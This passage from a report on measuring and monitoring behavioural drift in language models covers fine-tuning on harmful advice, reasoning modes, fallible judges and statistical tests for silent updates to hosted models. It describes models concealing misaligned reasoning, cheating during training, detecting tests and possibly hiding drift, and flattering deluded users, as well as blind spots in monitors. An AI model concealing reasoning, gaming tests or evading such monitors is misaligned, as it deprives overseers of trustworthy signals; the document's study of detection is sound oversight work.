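The model might reason its way to a harmful position and then conceal it, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen in a model that learned to cheat. To check, Kaplan ran the classifier on the end of the reasoning. At 75% harmful data, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. At 100%, the reverse was more common, with aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer in 22 of 335. This check is rough because he had validated the classifier on answers and not on reasoning, but it gives little evidence of concealment.

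Reasoning also raised the aligned rate of the model trained on correct advice to about 97%, and differences can look smaller near the top of a scale. Comparing odds allows for this. With reasoning off, 75% harmful data cut the odds of an aligned answer from 7.2 to 1.3, a factor of about 5.3. The same factor with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned rate from 96.6% to about 84%, a 12-point fall that the test would easily have detected. Compression near the top of the scale therefore explains only part of the effect.

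Kaplan offers two other explanations, which could both be true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to override what it has just learned.

The first of these fits other evidence that fine-tuned behaviour depends on cues from training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on data in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked for the answer formatted as a Python string. In another experiment, they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong trivia answers under a special prompt, then tested it with the same prompt and with reasoning turned off. It gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the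 time after ordinary training, 6.3% when the training answers included empty reasoning tags, and 3.1% when they included full reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning supplied a harmless explanation for the wrong answers. Training with reasoning tags but testing without reasoning could also have lowered the rates. Such a mismatch would not fully prevent misaligned answers, however. Kaplan reports that Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice with reasoning off and still found misaligned answers with reasoning on.

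The idea that reasoning generally restores safe behaviour has less support. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models and found that a model's activations at the first token of reasoning largely predicted whether it would refuse. Switching reasoning on did not consistently make any model both better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

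*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers in all four Qwen3 models tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the smallest increase was not significant. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but made the smallest and largest ones riskier. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that altered inputs degraded the alignment of Qwen3-8B more when it reasoned for longer.

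These studies mostly concern harmful requests to models that nobody had fine-tuned on bad advice, so they don't contradict Kaplan's result. But they make it unsafe to assume that reasoning will hide drift in other models or make them safer. Kaplan proposes fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included. If the drift then appears with reasoning on, the mismatch was probably why it hadn't appeared before.

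Kaplan treats the answers given with reasoning off as the ones that reveal what training did. But both settings use the same weights, and neither is obviously the model's true disposition. Switching reasoning off may not remove it completely either, since *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that some models with both modes still partly behave as if they were reasoning when it is off. His practical advice doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so developers should test both settings and report how long they let the model reason.

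### Selected questions and fallible judges

Both models are small, and Kaplan induced the drift deliberately with concentrated sets of bad advice. Kaplan tested most doses with a single training run each. The sharp change at 90% harmful data might come at a different point in a larger model, or not appear at all.

He also chose the self-interest and oversight batteries because they had shown the clearest shifts in a pilot of seven dispositions. To reduce the resulting bias, he wrote new stems, and the estimated fall in self-interest at 100% harmful data shrank from about 18 points to 12. In the pilot, the overall score across the seven dispositions had fallen by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. Separate batteries can therefore detect drift that is not visible in an average, but these results don't show how often other dispositions would drift.

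Kaplan checked the classifier against his own labels for just 20 answers and an AI assistant's labels for 60. The classifier agreed with these labels on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. Excluding unclear answers removed at least 24% of Llama's pairs, but its drift at 75% harmful data fell only from 18.6 points to 16.7. For Qwen with reasoning off, drift fell from 30.4 points to 27.5. The main results hold when unclear answers are excluded, but people outside the study should still label a larger sample.

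The choice of judge can affect a score more than the judge's consistency does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score on a safety benchmark. Kaplan's much lower figure comes from running one classifier twice, so it measures only how often that classifier's output changes between runs.

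Kaplan replies that a judge's biases cancel when it rates both versions, so it need not be more capable than the model it tests. That holds if the judge is equally strict with both, but some errors do not cancel. His medical classifier caught only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so a measured rise from 0% to 54% could understate a true rise to about 70%. If training also made the harmful advice subtler, the classifier might miss a larger share of it in the new version. Kaplan acknowledges that a change entirely within the judge's blind spots would go undetected.

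A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Two judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like test questions. He found that answers to the more test-like self-interest stems did not drift more or less than answers to the others. Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, when the prompt included the harmful examples, and those examples caused no drift. But nearly all the questions looked like tests, so comparing them with one another is weak evidence about how the model treats real users.

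Counting such mentions can also miss the problem, because a model could detect a test and change its behaviour in response without writing about either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, distinguishes the two. To defend against a model that hides drift on purpose, Kaplan suggests combining unpredictable questions taken from real use with readings of the model's internals, but he has not tested either against such a model.

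## Watching a hosted model for unannounced changes

Kaplan trained both of the versions he compared, so he knew how they differed. But a bank that rents its loan assistant can't keep a copy of the old version, because the model runs on the provider's servers, where the bank's software sends it loan applications through an application programming interface (API). The bank may not know when, or even whether, the provider has changed something.

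A model's name is only a partial guide to whether the model has changed. Some names, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, refer to whichever version the provider chooses. Others contain a date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which suggests a fixed snapshot, but snapshots don't always remain available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an attempt to repeat a fairness audit of four models, found only one still available under the same name. Even a dated model can give different answers if the provider changes the software that runs it.

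### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known drift study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any capability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that the first version of the study they criticised used only prime numbers. The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so the March model scored higher because of its usual guess. The drop disappeared when the models were tested on composite numbers.

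The 84.0% figure comes from a later version of the test, in which half the numbers were composite. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on it, so that strategy can't explain the March result. The later data also suggest that the model's behaviour changed. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, which raised the March model's accuracy by 24.4 points compared with asking only for the answer. The June model usually didn't follow this instruction and wrote a single word. Its short answers don't show whether it could still have worked through the steps.

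The coding results depended even more on how the researchers measured them. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June model put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of June's programs passed, compared with 52% of March's. A company that ran the output automatically would therefore have had many more failures, even though a programmer who copied out the code would have found that it worked more often.

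The study shows how much an update can change, but the March and June models were separate snapshots, so it isn't evidence that a provider changed a model without changing its name.

### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested a hosted model whose provider can change the version behind its name. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded each reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and positive ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. The researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from the SpiralBench benchmark for the same 14 opening prompts.

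In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's behaviour stayed roughly the same between the two tests, which makes it less likely that a change in the simulated user or the grader caused the reversal. With only 14 conversations on each date, the direction of the change is more convincing than its size. Kaplan points out that neither this study nor earlier ones on deployed models state the smallest change they could detect.

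Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaves differently through the API than on the ChatGPT website. It showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. Testers should therefore use the version they need to know about, such as the API for a bank that uses it, or the website for a regulator studying how ChatGPT responds to the public.

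Results can also change while a model's dated name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an evaluator and measured how strongly its judgements were coupled to another model's preferences. The coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but the zeros could also mean that the analysis software had stopped reading the answers correctly, for example because their format had changed.

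### Variation without an update

To recognize an update, a tester needs to know how much a model's answers vary when it hasn't been updated. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini through its API and to a small Llama model on a local machine. At a temperature of 0, the setting for randomness at which a model should always choose the most probable next token, gpt-4o-mini produced about seven different wordings in 30 runs and Llama about three (0.24 and 0.09 distinct answers per run). At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new wording.

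These figures count any change of wording, even if the meaning stays the same. Nicholson's description of the Llama model is also inconsistent, so the comparison between the two models is weak evidence. Comparing the answers themselves is more useful for monitoring. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of answers changed in the March version and 7.0% in the June version, while 27% changed between the two versions.

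In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain why answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. Providers process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculations. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

### Counting changed outcomes

A tester can send the same requests to a model at two times and count how many outcomes differ. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define

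D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g(x) is the outcome for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. Suppose that, out of 1,000 loan applications, a new version rejects 20 that the old one approved and approves 20 that it rejected. The approval rate stays the same, but D is 4%. Something similar happened when GPT-4 took a medical licensing exam. Its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

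D is usually above zero even without an update. If a model refuses a prompt with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% when q is 0.1 and 50% when q is 0.5. The bank should therefore compare D with the disagreement between two runs on the same day, as in Kaplan's null test.

A change in D may also be an improvement, so someone has to read the cases that changed. And D misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. If the assistant began giving false reasons in its rejection letters but rejected the same applicants, D would be zero.

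### Comparing distributions of text

Model equality testing compares the full text of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect completions of the same prompts from two sources, which can be one API at two different times. They count the positions at which two completions have the same token, then calculate

distance = average match within sample 1 + average match within sample 2 − 2 × average match between samples.

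Suppose two completions from March match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two from June, but a March completion and a June completion match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. Without a change, it would be close to zero. To see whether a distance of 6 could arise by chance, a tester can shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and count how often the distance is at least 6.

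With 25 prompts and about ten completions of each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The changes tested included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though its prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore detect a change without first guessing what it concerns.

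In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (services that each offer one model through an API) for Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The most expensive audit cost $0.93, and three audits of the cheapest endpoint cost less than $0.02 in total.

A bank that uses a closed model has no published weights to compare against, so it has to save a sample of answers when it starts. If later answers match that sample, this is limited evidence that the model has not changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, warns that passing it does not certify that a service provides the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

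### Tracking token probabilities

A model gives every possible token a probability before choosing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These can reveal a change that is hard to see in the text. If the probability of the word "approve" falls from 90% to 80%, most answers will stay the same, but the log probability will shift from −0.11 to −0.22.

Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They record the log probabilities of the top candidates, repeat the request, and calculate

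S = average over tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after|.

They use the same kind of shuffling to test whether S is larger than chance would produce. To compare methods, they made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. Some changes were as small as one step of fine-tuning. The table shows how often each method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one (50% is chance), and what hourly sampling would cost at GPT-4.1's prices.

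| Method | Changed model scored higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the main proven advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

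The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the GPT-4o snapshot that gave such different results in May and June 2026. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

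Many users can't apply this method because it requires log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognize the letter "x" and return a stored answer.

### Adding up small shifts with CUSUM

These tests compare two batches of answers, but a bank that tests its assistant every day doesn't know which days to compare. Sequential change detection updates a score after each batch and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this method for deployed models. One common rule, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page.

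Suppose the bank sends the same 400 prompts every day, and the model normally refuses 5% of them. The standard error of the daily refusal rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.09 percentage points. The bank converts each day's rate p_t into standard errors above the baseline and adds it to a running sum:

z_t = (p_t − 0.05)/0.0109

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5).

The sum starts at zero, and the bank raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 5. The 0.5 is an allowance that pulls the sum down on ordinary days. Since the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later rise.

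If the refusal rate jumps to about 8%, the first three days might give 8.0%, 7.5% and 8.5%. The sum would then reach 2.3, 4.0 and 6.8, triggering an alarm on the third day. On average, a rise to 8% triggers an alarm in about 3 days. A rise to 6% adds only about 0.42 to the sum each day and takes about 12 days to detect.

If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is about 940 days, assuming the daily rates follow a normal distribution. Refusal counts are slightly skewed towards high values, which shortens the interval to about 670 days. To detect a fall in refusals as well, the bank would need a second sum, which would roughly double the number of false alarms.

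A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day when the rate was more than three standard errors above the baseline. It would detect a rise to 8% about as quickly, but would take around five weeks to detect a rise to 6%, because it doesn't count recent days that were only slightly high.

CUSUM depends on an accurate baseline. If the normal refusal rate were 5.5% and the bank had set the baseline at 5%, it would get a false alarm about every 45 days. A baseline from one week of data has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a month. The bank should also check the standard error against the day-to-day variation in the refusal rate. Fixed prompts can make that variation smaller than the formula suggests, since a prompt that the model always refuses adds no noise, and a server problem that affects many answers at once can make it larger.

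The bank could use the same rule to monitor the assistant's preference for minority religions. Suppose the bank tests 200 pairs of applications a day and, as in the earlier illustration, 14.4% of pairs get different decisions. The approval gap then has a daily standard error of about 2.7 points. If the gap rose from 1 point to 3.7 points, the rule would take about 10 days to trigger an alarm.

### Harmless alarms and missed changes

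An alarm doesn't show that a change matters. A provider might change the assistant's punctuation, for example, without affecting any loan decisions. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. The bank should therefore use a cheap, sensitive test to decide when to run its paired applications, and use the results from those pairs to decide whether to stop using the model.

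Fixed questions can also become less useful over time. The provider receives every question the bank sends, so the questions could end up in training data, and the model could improve on them without improving on real applications. Questions can also become dated, as an application that quotes a 2025 interest rate may look odd two years later. The bank could refresh the set without losing its baseline by replacing a few questions at a time and running old and new ones together for a month.

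Updating the baseline can hide slow drift. Suppose the refusal rate rises by 0.2 points a month and the bank resets its baseline every month to the previous month's average. The measured rise stays well below the CUSUM allowance of about 0.54 points, so alarms will be rare even though the rate nearly doubles in two years. With the original baseline, the bank would probably get an alarm within about four months. Chauvin and colleagues' rule for commercial endpoints has the same weakness, because it compares one day's readings with the next day's and looks for sudden jumps. The bank can update its baseline for routine alerts, but it should also keep comparing new answers with the original ones.

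### Weights, system prompt or serving software

A detected change may come from the model's weights, its system prompt, or the serving software that routes requests and turns probabilities into text. OpenAI changed both the system prompt and the weights when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

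Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a drop in the quality of Claude's answers to three infrastructure bugs in the serving software. Users had begun to complain in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problem.

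The faults were hard to detect because they were intermittent. One bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and became more frequent from 29 August, according to Anthropic's status page, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

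The cheapest monitoring method might have missed such a fault at first. If a bug affects 1% of requests at random, there is a 79% chance that a day's 24 hourly queries will all miss it. About four of the bank's 400 daily prompts would hit it. If every affected answer failed and the normal failure rate was 5%, CUSUM would take about 13 days to raise an alarm. It could take far longer if the bug only made answers slightly worse.

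An outside user can sometimes narrow down the cause. The bank can run the published weights itself and compare the answers if the model is open-weight, or send the same prompts through another company that hosts it if the model is closed. If only one service has changed, its software is a more likely cause than the weights. If a chat website changes but the API doesn't, the system prompt or another part of the website is a plausible cause. A mixture of old and new kinds of answer on the same day suggests a fault on some servers or a gradual release. None of these patterns is conclusive, because a provider can change several things at once.

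*Auditing a Moving Target* keeps its prompts identical down to the byte, so a change in the prompts can't explain a difference in output. It is suitably cautious in reporting any difference only as a change in the output returned under the model's name. Providers may not explain such a change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.
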